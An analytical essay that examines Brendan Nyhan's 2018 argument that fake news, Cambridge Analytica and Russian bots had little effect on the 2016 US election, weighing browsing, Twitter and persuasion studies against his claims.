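# Brendan Nyhan's 2018 essay on the political power of fake news and bots

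## What the essay argued and what it was answering

On 13 February 2018 The New York Times published *Fake News and Bots May Be Worrisome, but Their Political Power Is Overblown*, a short essay by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan. It ran in the Upshot, the paper's section for data and analysis. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election of November 2016 against most forecasts, and Nyhan was responding to the suspicion that false news stories, Russian social media accounts or targeted online advertising had won it for him. Without claiming that such material changed no votes, Nyhan argued that it was unlikely to have changed many, because most attempts at political persuasion change very few.

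Nyhan was then a professor of government at Dartmouth College and a regular Upshot contributor. He studied misperceptions, conspiracy theories and the media's role in spreading or correcting them. In 2001 he and two friends had started Spinsanity, one of the first political fact-checking websites, according to a profile that Dartmouth published in late 2017. In that profile he said the most novel things about fake news in 2016 were the scale of its reach and the operations people had set up to produce it continuously. In the essay, a few months later, he turned to the separate question of how that reach had affected votes.

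### The claims about 2016

The claims began within a day of the result. Max Read, a former editor of Gawker, wrote a New York magazine piece whose headline credited Facebook with Trump's victory. Part of his case had little to do with false stories. Political Wire's *Trump Won Because of Facebook* (2016) quoted his argument that Trump could reach voters outside the party organizations and that Facebook connected those supporters to one another. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci put more weight on falsehood. Fortune (2016) quoted her view that in a close election, filter bubbles and algorithms had become weapons for spreading misinformation.

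Paul Horner, who made his living from viral hoaxes, made a bolder claim. He told The Washington Post that he thought Trump was in the White House because of him. Horner said Trump's campaign manager had posted as fact a story Horner had invented about a protester paid $3,500. Later in the interview, he said he "didn't know" whether he had elected Trump, as Talking Points Memo noted in *Viral Fake News Writer Thinks He's Part Of The Reason*.

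Such remarks rested on counts of Facebook engagement. Craig Silverman of BuzzFeed compared the 20 most popular false election stories on Facebook in the last three months of the campaign with the 20 most popular stories from 19 major news sites. The false stories drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments, against about 7.4 million for the real ones. The Senate Intelligence Committee repeated these figures in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019). The most popular false story was a report that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, the economists Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) described commentators' argument that Trump would have lost without false stories, because the stories spread widely, many people who saw them believed them, and most of the popular ones favored him. But Silverman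 counted engagements rather than people, and only for the most popular stories of each kind, so his figures don't measure how many voters read false stories or changed their minds because of them.

The claim about targeted advertising came instead from a company's boasts. Cambridge Analytica was a British firm that sold voter data and targeting to campaigns, including Trump's. The morning after the election, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, announced that its "revolutionary approach to data-driven communication" had played an integral part in the win. In December the journalists Hannes Grassegger and Mikael Krogerus told the story at length in *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (2016). Nix told them that the firm had profiled the personality of every adult in the United States, some 220 million people, and could tailor messages to each person. An advertisement for gun rights would show an anxious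 voter a burglar's hand, and would show a voter attached to tradition a man and a child out shooting ducks.

Grassegger and Krogerus offered clues that this had worked, such as Ted Cruz's rise in the Republican primaries, Trump's low spending and a fall in early voting by African Americans. All of these could have other explanations. The firm would not provide proof that its methods worked, and after the German version of the article appeared, a spokesperson said the firm had hardly used personality profiling.

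Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, later examined Cambridge Analytica's servers and documents. It told Parliament that the company had bought large amounts of commercial data about American voters and combined them with data derived from Facebook on about 30 million of them (ICO 2020). The company relied mainly on widely available software for its analysis, and some of its staff doubted both the predictions and what their leaders were telling the public. The ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used the Facebook data. It was investigating data protection and did not measure effects on votes, but its findings remove most of the reason to think that Cambridge Analytica had a persuasive tool that other campaigns lacked.

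### Fake news, bots, trolls and the Internet Research Agency

Public discussion used "fake news and bots" to cover several things, and the evidence about each is different. Fake news here means articles from websites that imitate news outlets but lack their checks and often publish false claims. Many of the people behind these sites wanted advertising money, and some had no background in politics or did not live in the United States. Some researchers measure fake news by listing the websites and counting every visit to them, including visits to accurate articles. Allcott and Gentzkow instead counted 156 individual stories with no factual basis, drawn from fact-checkers' archives and a list by Silverman, so they missed any false story that those sources had not recorded.

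A bot is a social media account that posts automatically. Bots are not inherently deceptive, and Howard, Bolsover and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *What Were Michigan Voters Sharing Over Twitter* that they can deliver ordinary news as well as spam and harassment. They are useful to propagandists because they post quickly, are easy to create in large numbers and can pass for people. A troll is a person who posts under a false identity to provoke or influence others, in this case for pay.

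The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St. Petersburg that employed such trolls. The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded it, and the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the Russian government had tasked and supported its work on the election. A former employee described 12-hour shifts with a quota of five political posts, ten nonpolitical ones and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. By July 2016 more than 80 people worked in its US department, running accounts and pages in the names of invented Americans. The committee attributed over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets to the IRA. The agency spent relatively little on advertising, about $100,000 on Facebook ads over two years, when its operations cost about $1.25 million a month.

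Nyhan wrote of "Russian bots", a loose label for an operation in which paid staff wrote much of the content. Three days after his essay appeared, a US grand jury indicted the IRA, two other companies and 13 Russians for conspiracy to defraud the United States and related crimes. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, said the indictment did not allege that the defendants' conduct had altered the election's outcome. Prosecutors did not need to show an effect on votes to bring those charges, so the lack of such an allegation is not evidence for or against an effect.

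### The argument

Nyhan opened by asking how easy it is to change people's votes, and answered that most forms of political persuasion "seem to have little effect at all". He then named three suspected influences (false articles, Cambridge Analytica's advertising and content promoted by Russian bots) and wrote that much remained to be learned about them, "but people should not assume they had huge effects".

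Nyhan drew his evidence from ordinary campaigning. Television advertising is probably more powerful than a link in a Facebook feed, yet by one estimate an additional television ad shifts only about two votes in 10,000. Researchers who pooled experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, found that it had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Field experiments with online political ads also found no effect distinguishable from zero. Minds are hard to change because most voters have settled loyalties before a campaign begins.

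Nyhan then gave readers three questions to ask about claims of "vast persuasion effects from dubious online content", as Nieman Lab quoted him in its weekly roundup. The first is how many people saw the material, which counts of shares or retweets don't measure. The second is whether those people were persuadable. He cited his own study of web browsing, which found that visits to fake news sites were concentrated among Americans with the most conservative information diets, who were unlikely to be choosing between Trump and Hillary Clinton. The third is what share of their news the material made up. For this he compared Twitter's figures on Russian bots with the total volume of election tweets.

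The checks matter because a false story's total effect is the number of voters it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each. If a story reached ten million voters and worked as well as one extra television ad, at two votes in 10,000, it would shift about 2,000 votes nationwide, and fewer if its readers were more partisan than the average television viewer.

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

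1. Familiar forms of campaign persuasion change very few votes.
2. Fake news and bot posts reached fewer people than the alarming totals suggest, made up a small part of what those people saw, and went largely to people who had already made up their minds.
3. Fake news and bot posts are not vastly more persuasive, per exposure, than familiar forms of campaigning.
4. So nobody should assume that they had huge effects on how people voted.

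Nyhan supported the first two premises with studies. The third, which connects them to the conclusion, rests on analogy. The studies he cited measured either the effect of other messages or the audience for fake news, but not the effect of fake news on votes in 2016. The analogy has some merit, since party loyalty ought to blunt the effect of a false article as much as that of a true advertisement. But it could fail, because readers know that an advertisement is meant to win their votes, whereas a fabricated report looks like news, may come from a friend, and can contain a more damaging charge than any campaign would risk making.

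A year earlier, Allcott and Gentzkow had used similar reasoning to calculate how persuasive a fake story would have to be, compared with a television ad, for fake news to have changed the election result. From a survey taken three weeks after the election, they estimated that the average American of voting age saw and remembered 0.92 fake stories favoring Trump and 0.23 favoring Clinton. They assumed that each remembered story had a fixed probability of winning over a reader who did not already support the candidate it favored, that these effects added up, and that stories for one side canceled stories for the other. For fake news to have changed the result, that probability would have to be about 0.0073, or 73 voters in 10,000. A single story would then be as persuasive as 36 television ads, at the rate Nyhan also used of roughly two votes in 10,000 per ad. Under the alternative assumptions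 they tried, the lowest figure was 13 ads.

Their estimate leaves out stories that the fact-checkers missed and stories that readers saw but forgot, and it treats every voter and every state alike. It still fills a gap in Nyhan's reasoning. He argued against *huge* effects, but Trump's victory depended on a combined total of fewer than 80,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, so a small effect could have decided the election. On the estimate's assumptions, though, a fake story could have been ten times as persuasive as a television ad without changing the result.

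### What Nyhan conceded and what he left out

Nyhan conceded at the end of the essay that the findings were no reason to stop worrying about what fake news and bots mean for American democracy. He wrote that such material can mislead people, drive them further apart, make them trust the press less and distort public debate. He objected to remedies built on "hype or speculation". The harms he listed include much of what the IRA was trying to do. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, most of its effort went into divisive subjects such as race, immigration and gun rights, and its activity rose after election day. One former employee described the task as setting Americans against their own government, an aim the IRA could achieve without changing any votes.

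Nyhan did not discuss three other routes of influence. The first is turnout. The studies he relied on concern which candidate people choose, but a message can also affect whether they vote. The story Grassegger and Krogerus told included a senior Trump campaign official's talk of "suppressing" the vote among groups likely to support Clinton, though Cambridge Analytica denied any part in discouraging voters. The second is the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and released during the campaign, which the Senate committee treated as a line of attack distinct from the IRA's posts. These were largely genuine documents, and they reached the public mainly through news coverage. The third is journalists' coverage of online material, which may influence even voters who never see the original. Nyhan's remark about distorted public debate comes close to this last route, but he did not pursue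 it.

The Times headline goes further than the essay. "Political power" includes turnout, the news agenda and public trust as well as persuasion, and "overblown" is a verdict, whereas Nyhan had mostly cautioned readers about what to assume. When he posted the opening on his own website, he titled it "Persuasion effects of fake news overblown", which keeps the verdict but limits it to the kind of effect his evidence concerned. A year later, after he had moved to Michigan, his wording was more precise. In a passage that the University of Michigan quoted in *Why fears of fake news are overhyped* (2019), he wrote that there was "no credible evidence" that seeing fake news had altered the result in 2016. That describes what researchers had been able to show and leaves open the possibility of an effect that nobody had measured.

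## How many people saw fake news and Russian posts

Nyhan took his evidence on exposure from a study of Americans' web browsing that he had conducted with Andrew Guess of Princeton and Jason Reifler of the University of Exeter, and from figures that Twitter had given Congress a few weeks earlier. The study's numbers rose substantially before publication, and Twitter's figures covered less than the phrase "Russian bots" suggests.

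### The browsing study

Surveys about fake news depend on people remembering what they read. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2018) avoided that problem by using browsing records. The survey company YouGov runs a panel whose members let software log the pages they visit. YouGov questioned 3,251 of them in late October 2016 and could supply page-by-page records from a laptop or desktop computer for 2,525. The records ran from 7 October to 14 November, covering the last month of the campaign and the week after it. The researchers could therefore match each person's choice of candidate to the articles they opened. They weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

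The researchers also ranked people's information diets from most liberal to most conservative. Each news site had a score based on how often liberals and conservatives shared it on Facebook. The researchers averaged the scores of the sites each person visited, then sorted people into ten equal groups by their averages.

Guess and his co-authors still had to decide which sites counted as fake news. For the January 2018 draft, which the essay used, they began with the false stories that Allcott and Gentzkow had collected. They kept sites that had published at least two of these stories, if at least 80% of the site's false stories favored the same candidate. To isolate the new sites that had appeared around the election, they then dropped any site that an earlier study of Facebook had classified as hard news, meaning national news, politics or world affairs. That study classified sites by subject,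 not accuracy, so this step also removed Breitbart, Infowars and the Daily Caller. The final list had 92 sites, 87 of them pro-Trump.

On that definition, 27.4% of American adults, or more than 65 million people, visited a fake news site during the five and a half weeks. Among Trump supporters, 40% opened at least one article from a pro-Trump site, and the whole group averaged 13.1 articles. Among Clinton supporters, 15% opened at least one, and the group averaged half an article. The 10% of Americans with the most conservative news diets averaged 33 articles, while the next 10% averaged about four. Nyhan drew on these results when he wrote that the audience was "not exactly swing voters".

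### A longer list of sites

For the version published in a journal in 2020, *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler switched to a list of 490 sites that Nir Grinberg and colleagues had compiled for a study of Twitter. Journalists and fact-checkers had already identified 382 of them as publishers of false stories, and Grinberg's team had added 108 after examining how the sites were edited. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler also replaced the term "fake news" with "untrustworthy websites". The respondents, their browsing records and the dates stayed the same, so comparing the two versions shows how much the estimates depend on the definition.

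| | January 2018 draft | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on the list | 92 | 490 |
| Americans who visited at least one | 27.4% | 44.3% |
| Average share of news reading | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Share of Trump supporters' news reading | 6.2% (all fake news sites) | 11.0% (untrustworthy conservative sites) |
| Concentration of visits | 58.9% from the most conservative tenth | 62% from the most conservative fifth |

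Nyhan's point about proportion holds up reasonably well. Even with the longer list, about 94% of the average American's news reading came from sites not on it. But for Trump supporters, listed sites accounted for about one article in nine, so "only about 6 percent" is no longer accurate.

Nyhan's point about persuadable voters still holds, but less strongly. The people whose reading was most conservative still read the most articles from untrustworthy conservative sites. The top tenth averaged 91 articles and the next tenth 25. In that top tenth, 89% preferred Trump to Clinton. Guess and colleagues also found that people who read more ordinary news were more likely to visit these sites. Among Trump supporters, 80% of those who read the most hard news had visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 31% of those who read the least. This fits the essay's description of the audience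 as political enthusiasts.

The suggestion that few people saw the material has the weakest support. The 44.3% share amounts to over 100 million adults. More than a quarter of Clinton supporters opened an article on an untrustworthy conservative site, as did between 31% and 48% of people in each of the eight less conservative groups. A small group did most of the heavy reading, but many people read these articles occasionally. If every article has the same small effect, most of the effect fell on people who already supported Trump. But occasional readers matter more if one memorable falsehood can do the damage and later ones add little.

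Including or excluding a single site could also change the results. In the draft, Trump supporters read 13.1 more articles from pro-Trump fake news sites than Clinton supporters did, after adjustment for age, education and similar differences. Leaving out one borderline site, Independent Journal Review, cut the gap to 6.9. Adding Breitbart raised it to 20.0. Trump supporters read more in every version, so the direction of the finding is secure, but its size depends on which sites are counted.

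A much stricter definition would count only articles that fact-checkers had found false. In the published paper, 111 of the 2,525 respondents, about 4%, had opened an article that the researchers could match to a fact-check finding it false (three of the 111 had also read the fact-check). That figure surely understates exposure to falsehood, because fact-checkers examine a small fraction of what sites publish. Counting every visit to a listed site overstates it, because the sites also carried accurate reports. Fact-checkers judged more than 93% of the articles they checked from the 490 sites false, but they tend to pick claims that already look doubtful.

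### What the browsing records missed

Neither version covers the Facebook feed. If a person saw a false headline there and scrolled past it, the data did not record it, although the headline alone may have made an impression. This is a serious gap because Facebook was an important route to these sites. In the published data, Facebook was among the last few pages people visited in the 30 seconds before 15.1% of visits to untrustworthy sites, compared with 5.9% of visits to hard news. In a footnote to the draft, Guess and colleagues called their estimates "a lower bound of fake news consumption", partly for this reason and partly because they had left out sites such as Breitbart. Nyhan's essay did not mention this caution.

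The main analysis also left out mobile browsing because YouGov had phone records for only 19% of respondents, and those records showed which site a person had visited but not which article. Browsing data couldn't capture false stories that people heard from friends or the ordinary press. But the visits it did capture were not accidental clicks, since people spent an average of 64 seconds on an article from an untrustworthy site, compared with 42 seconds on one from a hard news site.

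*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* (Grinberg and colleagues, 2019) helps with part of the gap because it covers exposure on a social media platform. It reports that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news there. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock cite this result alongside their own in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (2023). Exposure was even more concentrated than in the browsing records, which counts in Nyhan's favor. But only a minority of Americans used Twitter, and the Twitter data don't show that Facebook feeds followed the same pattern.

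### A test of votes and turnout

In the published paper, Guess and colleagues also examined whether visiting these sites was associated with a change in votes, which they had not done in the draft. They knew which candidate each respondent had supported in July 2016. They recorded who visited untrustworthy conservative sites between 7 and 21 October, then compared visitors with non-visitors on support for Trump in the late October survey and on turnout in official voter records. They adjusted for July preference, information diet, political interest and demographics, and for turnout they also adjusted for whether people had voted in earlier elections.

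Support for Trump was about five percentage points higher among visitors than among otherwise similar non-visitors, with a confidence interval from one point lower to 11 points higher. For turnout the difference was four points, with an interval from two points lower to ten points higher. The data are therefore compatible with either no effect or a large one. The researchers could confidently rule out only effects of ten points or more on support for Trump and nine or more on turnout.

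Those limits are far too wide to settle the argument about 2016. If visits had raised support for Trump by five points among just a quarter of voters, his national share would have risen by more than one point. A shift of that size in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have exceeded his combined margin there. Even a tighter estimate could not have shown that the visits caused the change, because the study was observational and people who were warming to Trump may have sought out pro-Trump sites.

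In the draft, the researchers had relied on Allcott and Gentzkow to write that fake news was unlikely to have changed the outcome. In the published paper, they accordingly wrote that their results were too imprecise to support or reject the claim that it had. Nyhan's warning against assuming huge effects is consistent with that, but his own data do little to show that the effects are small.

### Twitter's count of Russian bots

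Nyhan wrote that Russian bots had tweeted 2.1 million times before the election, accounting for 1% of election-related tweets and 0.5% of views of such tweets. The figures came from Twitter, whose acting general counsel, Sean Edgett, had testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in October 2017 and answered follow-up questions in writing on 19 January 2018. In *Sean Edgett’s Answers to Questions for the Record* (2018), he reported about 2.12 million automated, election-related tweets from Russian-linked accounts between 1 September and 15 November 2016, a period that included the week after the vote. Within seven days of posting, the tweets had received about 454.7 million impressions (displays of a tweet to a user), or 0.49% of the impressions for all election-related tweets. Twitter's *Retrospective Review* (2019) repeated the tweet count, put it at 1.00% of the election-related total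 and attributed it to 50,258 accounts.

Twitter could count only the accounts it had found. In its first report to Congress, less than three months earlier, it had counted 1.4 million tweets with up to 288 million views, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We must do better,’ social media giants tell Congress*. Both numbers had grown by more than half by the time Nyhan used them.

The 1% figure covers only tweets that Twitter classed as election-related and that came from automated accounts with some sign of a link to Russia. Twitter investigated the Internet Research Agency (IRA) separately, and by the end of January 2018 it had identified 3,814 accounts connected to the agency. The 1% figure therefore does not measure the work of the IRA's trolls, which most people had in mind when they talked about Russian interference.

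An average across all election tweets can also hide large differences between topics. Under the hashtag #PodestaEmails, which concerned the stolen emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, accounts with potential links to Russia posted slightly under 5% of the tweets, and Edgett said only that these tweets drew "less than 20%" of the impressions. These accounts may therefore have had a far larger presence in that conversation than the overall figure of half a percent suggests.

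If 454.7 million impressions were 0.49% of the total, users saw election tweets about 93 billion times in those weeks. The comparison puts an alarming number in proportion, as Nyhan intended, and makes it implausible that bots dominated what people read about the election on Twitter. But it doesn't show how many persuadable people saw the bots' posts or what effect the posts had. When a senator asked Edgett whether the posts had affected the result, he said Twitter had no way to determine that.

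The available numbers for the IRA's own accounts are harder to interpret. Fortune (2018) reported that Twitter notified 1.4 million people in the United States that they had followed one of these accounts or engaged directly with its posts. Twitter acknowledged that the notices would not reach everyone who had seen the content. Twitter (2018) added that most engagement was with a very small number of the accounts, and Gregory Eady and colleagues later found that a small group of users accounted for most of the exposure.

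Facebook gave a much larger figure, saying that IRA posts might have reached 126 million users. Fox News' *Twitter executive 'troubled' by reports platform was misused* gave the period as January 2015 to August 2017, which includes more than nine months after the election. Someone who scrolled past a single post in the summer of 2017 would count the same as someone who read dozens before voting. The figure is an upper estimate of how many people the IRA could have reached and doesn't measure how much any of them saw.

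### Exposure in later elections

In a passage that the University of Michigan quoted in 2019, Nyhan wrote that even fewer people had read fake news directly before the 2018 midterms than in 2016. However, Moore and his co-authors note that another group of researchers judged exposure "generally stable" from 2016 to the end of 2018. They suspect that the two groups disagree partly because they used different lists of sites.

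For the 2020 election, Moore and colleagues repeated the 2016 study as closely as they could, with 1,151 adults from the same YouGov panel over the same period around election day. They updated the list of untrustworthy sites to 1,796, which should have made visits easier to find. Even so, only 26.2% of Americans had visited one, compared with 44.3% in 2016. Those who did averaged 22.8 visits, down from 32.1, while visits to hard news sites held steady.

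The fall is probably smaller than those two percentages suggest, because the 2020 figure includes phones and tablets and the 2016 figure does not. On laptops and desktops alone, 34.2% of the 2020 participants had visited an untrustworthy site, which is still a clear decline. The decline came mainly from people with liberal information diets, and there was no statistically significant change among those with the most conservative diets. The 2020 audience was smaller and more one-sided than the 2016 audience, and closer to the one Nyhan described in 2018.

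*Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, a study of 1,069 adults, found that the share of Americans visiting such sites dropped again in 2024, although those who still visited them did so more often. Sites with AI-generated content reached more people than before but made up a small fraction of the total. Ross Dahlke, who had worked on the 2020 study, put the 2024 share at about 16% in a conference talk summarized by Bruns (2026) in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*. By 2024, Facebook was the source of only about 3% of visits.

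Some of this decline may reflect a shift to apps and feeds, where people increasingly get news. Browsing records don't capture what people see there, and a false claim in a video or group chat doesn't need a website. Despite the measured decline, 56% of the 1,000 Americans surveyed in Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites* (2025) thought that a larger share of the public had visited untrustworthy websites during the 2024 presidential election than during the 2020 election. Only 8% thought that the share had fallen.

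## Whether such content changes votes

A false article or Russian post, however widely seen, could affect the result only by changing how some readers voted or whether they voted. Nyhan relied on research about ordinary campaigning, which is strong for canvassing and mail but weaker for advertising. Other researchers have since looked for effects of the 2016 material itself.

### Canvassing, mail and phone calls

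The finding that campaign contact has an average effect of zero comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). The paper pools 49 field experiments, which compare voters randomly chosen for contact with voters nobody contacted. In the 40 existing experiments, the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organization. Those also averaged zero, and they increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold.

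The random assignment answers an old objection, that both sides' messages work but cancel each other out. An opponent who doesn't know which voters a campaign contacted can't aim replies only at those voters, so a real effect would still show up in the comparison.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard most of what they care to remember and use the party label to decide how to vote. In primaries and ballot measures, where no party label separates the options, campaign contact did change votes. It also seemed to work many months before a general election, but the effect faded before election day.

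This explanation only partly covers fake news, because voters can't already have absorbed a charge that somebody invented last week. Campaign contact also did persuade people in a few general elections where a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side told conflicted voters about it. The writer of a fabricated story can attribute any unpopular position to a candidate. But the campaigns that succeeded had spent heavily on finding persuadable voters, whereas most heavy readers of fake news were already committed.

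Kalla and Broockman wrote that their best guess for the effect of online and television advertising was also zero, but that they had less evidence for it. They did not cover the effects of media coverage.

### Television advertising

Nyhan's estimate for television, about two votes in 10,000 per additional ad, appears to come from Spenkuch and Toniatti's *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018). In their 2020 paper, Guess and colleagues cited the same work for a range of one to three people in 10,000.

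Campaigns buy television time by media market, a group of counties that receive the same local stations. Two neighboring counties in the same state can see very different numbers of ads just because a market boundary runs between them. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared such pairs in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, using audience data to estimate how many ads people saw. When the average person saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates moved by about half a percentage point, or 2.3 votes in 10,000 per ad.

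Spenkuch and Toniatti presented this number as evidence against the view that advertising has minimal effects. Nyhan could fairly use it for the opposite point, because an effect that is tiny per ad can still matter to a campaign that shows each voter dozens of ads. Spenkuch and Toniatti found almost no effect on total turnout, but when they compared voters living close together on opposite sides of a market boundary, advertising seemed to change which party's supporters turned out. They concluded that this could explain much of the effect on vote shares, so the number may not measure persuasion.

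If fake news affects turnout, it matters less that few of its heavy readers were swing voters. It can't win over people who already support Trump, but it might motivate them to vote. Guess and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2020, and also that hostile content might discourage a candidate's likely supporters from voting.

However, the evidence on turnout is mixed. Kalla and Broockman found no clear sign that persuasive contact brought a candidate's supporters to the polls. An extension of the border comparison to the presidential elections from 2000 to 2016 found that 100 more airings of a candidate's ads raised that candidate's vote share by only about 0.02 percentage points. In voter records from 2008 to 2018, advertising had no consistent relationship with which party's supporters turned out. Ads had much larger effects in races for Congress, governor and lesser state offices,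 where voters know less about the candidates. That pattern favors Nyhan's argument, since nearly all voters in 2016 had an opinion of Trump or Clinton.

Partisan news is a harder comparison for his argument. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite earlier research in which the arrival of Fox News on local cable systems raised the Republican presidential vote by about half a point. By that estimate, the channel changed the behavior of 11.6% of the people it reached and could have influenced, far more than any estimate for ads. They note that a few dozen 30-second ads provide less exposure than a channel available all year, and that in theory slanted news should persuade more than advertising because audiences expect less bias from journalists than from campaigns. Fake news articles share that advantage because they look like journalism, but most readers' exposure to them was closer to a handful of ads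 than to a year of television.

### An illustration with the 2016 margins

Suppose the average voter read five pro-Trump articles from fake news sites, and each article had the same effect as one television ad, moving the gap between the candidates by two votes in 10,000. Together, the five articles would move the gap by ten votes in 10,000, or 0.1 percentage points. Five is a plausible figure, given the browsing records for the shorter list of sites.

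Trump won Michigan by 0.23 points, Pennsylvania by 0.72 and Wisconsin by 0.77. Clinton needed all three states for a majority in the Electoral College, so an even shift across them would have changed the outcome only if it exceeded Wisconsin's margin. At five articles per voter, each article would have needed nearly eight times the effect of an ad to produce that shift.

The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. With the longer list of sites, the browsing records imply about 14 visits per adult. Even if all of them had favored Trump, the shift would be just under 0.3 points, which is more than his margin in Michigan but well below his margin in Wisconsin. If "two votes" means two people switching from Clinton to Trump, rather than a two-vote change in the gap, both results double, to 0.2 and just under 0.6 points.

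The calculation also assumes that exposure was the same in every state, that the effects of separate articles add up, and that headlines had no effect on people who never clicked. The most doubtful assumption is that an article works like an ad. To check it, researchers need data on who saw the material and how they voted.

### Russian posts on Twitter

The vote test by Guess and colleagues was compatible with anything from no effect to a large one. A more precise test covers the IRA's tweets. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 American Twitter users who had answered surveys in April 2016 and again just before the election. YouGov asked them afterward how they had voted. The researchers also collected the posts from these users' timelines during the campaign, so they didn't have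 to rely on users' memories. They counted every post in a timeline as an exposure, whether or not the user noticed it.

One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. Most exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts, so people could receive the posts without following a Russian account. In the last month of the campaign, the median user had no Russian posts in their timeline, and the average was about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

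Eady and colleagues compared each person's preference between Clinton and Trump in April with that person's eventual vote, and checked whether people with more exposure to the Russian posts had moved further toward Trump. They used the results to estimate how the group would have voted with no exposure. They estimated that the posts lowered the Trump vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. A broader measure, which also counted Clinton supporters who stayed home or chose a minor party as a gain for Trump, gave a fall of about 0.4 points. They also detected no relationship between exposure and people's positions on eight policy issues, including the border wall and tariffs on China.

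Eady and colleagues compared the upper end of their estimates with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but that comparison needs two adjustments. First, their main measure counts people who switched between the candidates, and each switch changes the gap by two votes. At the upper end, a net switch of 0.78% of voters to Trump would shift the gap by about 1.6 points. Second, the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who made up about a fifth of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the national gap would shift by about 0.3 points. That is less than Wisconsin's margin, so the effect would have been too small to explain Trump's win there unless exposure was much heavier than elsewhere.

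Eady and colleagues stress that they can't confidently call the relationship causal, because the posts weren't assigned at random and people choose whom to follow. The researchers compared each person's answers with their earlier ones, which removed the influence of fixed traits such as upbringing, but not of anything that changed during the campaign and affected both a person's timeline and vote. The results also depend mainly on the few heavily exposed users, who were mostly strong Republicans with little room to move toward Trump. The results are therefore better evidence about what the posts did in 2016 than about what the same posts might do to undecided voters.

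The results also don't cover Facebook or Instagram, where the IRA was active too, and the analysis leaves out images and videos. But they are the best evidence available on the claim that Russian tweets won the election, and they count strongly against it.

An earlier study, published by Christopher Bail and colleagues in 2020, reached a similar conclusion. Bail's team surveyed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users and found no evidence that the IRA had changed their opinions or voting decisions, according to *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact by Russia's Internet Research* (Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues, 2021). Dutta and colleagues object that people with fairly strong party loyalties are the hardest to sway. Timing is a bigger problem for applying the result to 2016, because the data came from a single month about a year after the election, when Twitter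 had already removed many of the Russian accounts.

Dutta and colleagues instead studied users whom IRA accounts had mentioned, replied to and retweeted, comparing their tweets before and after the first contact. Afterward, these users tweeted more and mentioned both Trump and Clinton more often. Their behavior also differed from that of a random comparison group. But the IRA did not pick its targets at random, and people drawn into political arguments may have been growing more active anyway. Dutta and colleagues say that they did not set out to establish cause, and a change in how people tweet does not show that their votes changed.

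### Two claims of large effects

Richard Gunther, Paul Beck and Erik Nisbet, scholars associated with an election project at Ohio State University, used a December 2016 survey of 1,600 people and reached a very different conclusion. They focused on 585 respondents who said they had voted for Barack Obama in 2012, because Clinton would probably have won if she had kept his supporters. They reported in The Conversation's *Could “fake news” have helped determine the outcome of the 2016 presidential* that only 77% of this group had voted for her.

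The survey asked whether three false statements were true: that Clinton was in very poor health because of a serious illness, that she had approved weapons sales to Islamic jihadists, including ISIS, and that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. Among former Obama voters, 89% of those who believed none of the statements voted for Clinton, compared with 61% of those who believed one and 17% of those who believed two or three. After adjusting for party, ideology, views of the economy, demographics and feelings about the two candidates, the researchers found that those who believed at least one statement were still 3.3 times as likely to have deserted the Democratic ticket.

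This striking pattern doesn't establish whether people formed the beliefs before or after deciding how to vote. Someone who had already decided against Clinton would be more willing to believe that she was ill or had armed terrorists, and could have adopted the belief after voting. Adjusting for feelings about the candidates doesn't solve this, because the survey measured those feelings after the election too. Guess and colleagues add that a postelection survey can't establish that respondents had heard the claims before they voted. The survey also didn't trace the beliefs to fake news sites, and its researchers noted that partisan and mainstream outlets had spread all three claims.

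Gunther, Beck and Nisbet acknowledged that their data could not prove causation, but still called it "highly likely" that fake news was enough to influence the outcome. Beck was more cautious in remarks quoted in Sunny 95's *OSU study*, saying they could not tell whether the effect was large enough to make a difference. That statement fits the study's design better.

The other large estimate came from a 2018 working paper by the economists Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Tho Pham and Oleksandr Talavera, who calculated that bots might have added 3.23 percentage points to Trump's share of the vote. That would have been more than enough to decide the election. The calculation depended on bots' tweets affecting people's tweets, and on people's tweets affecting votes.

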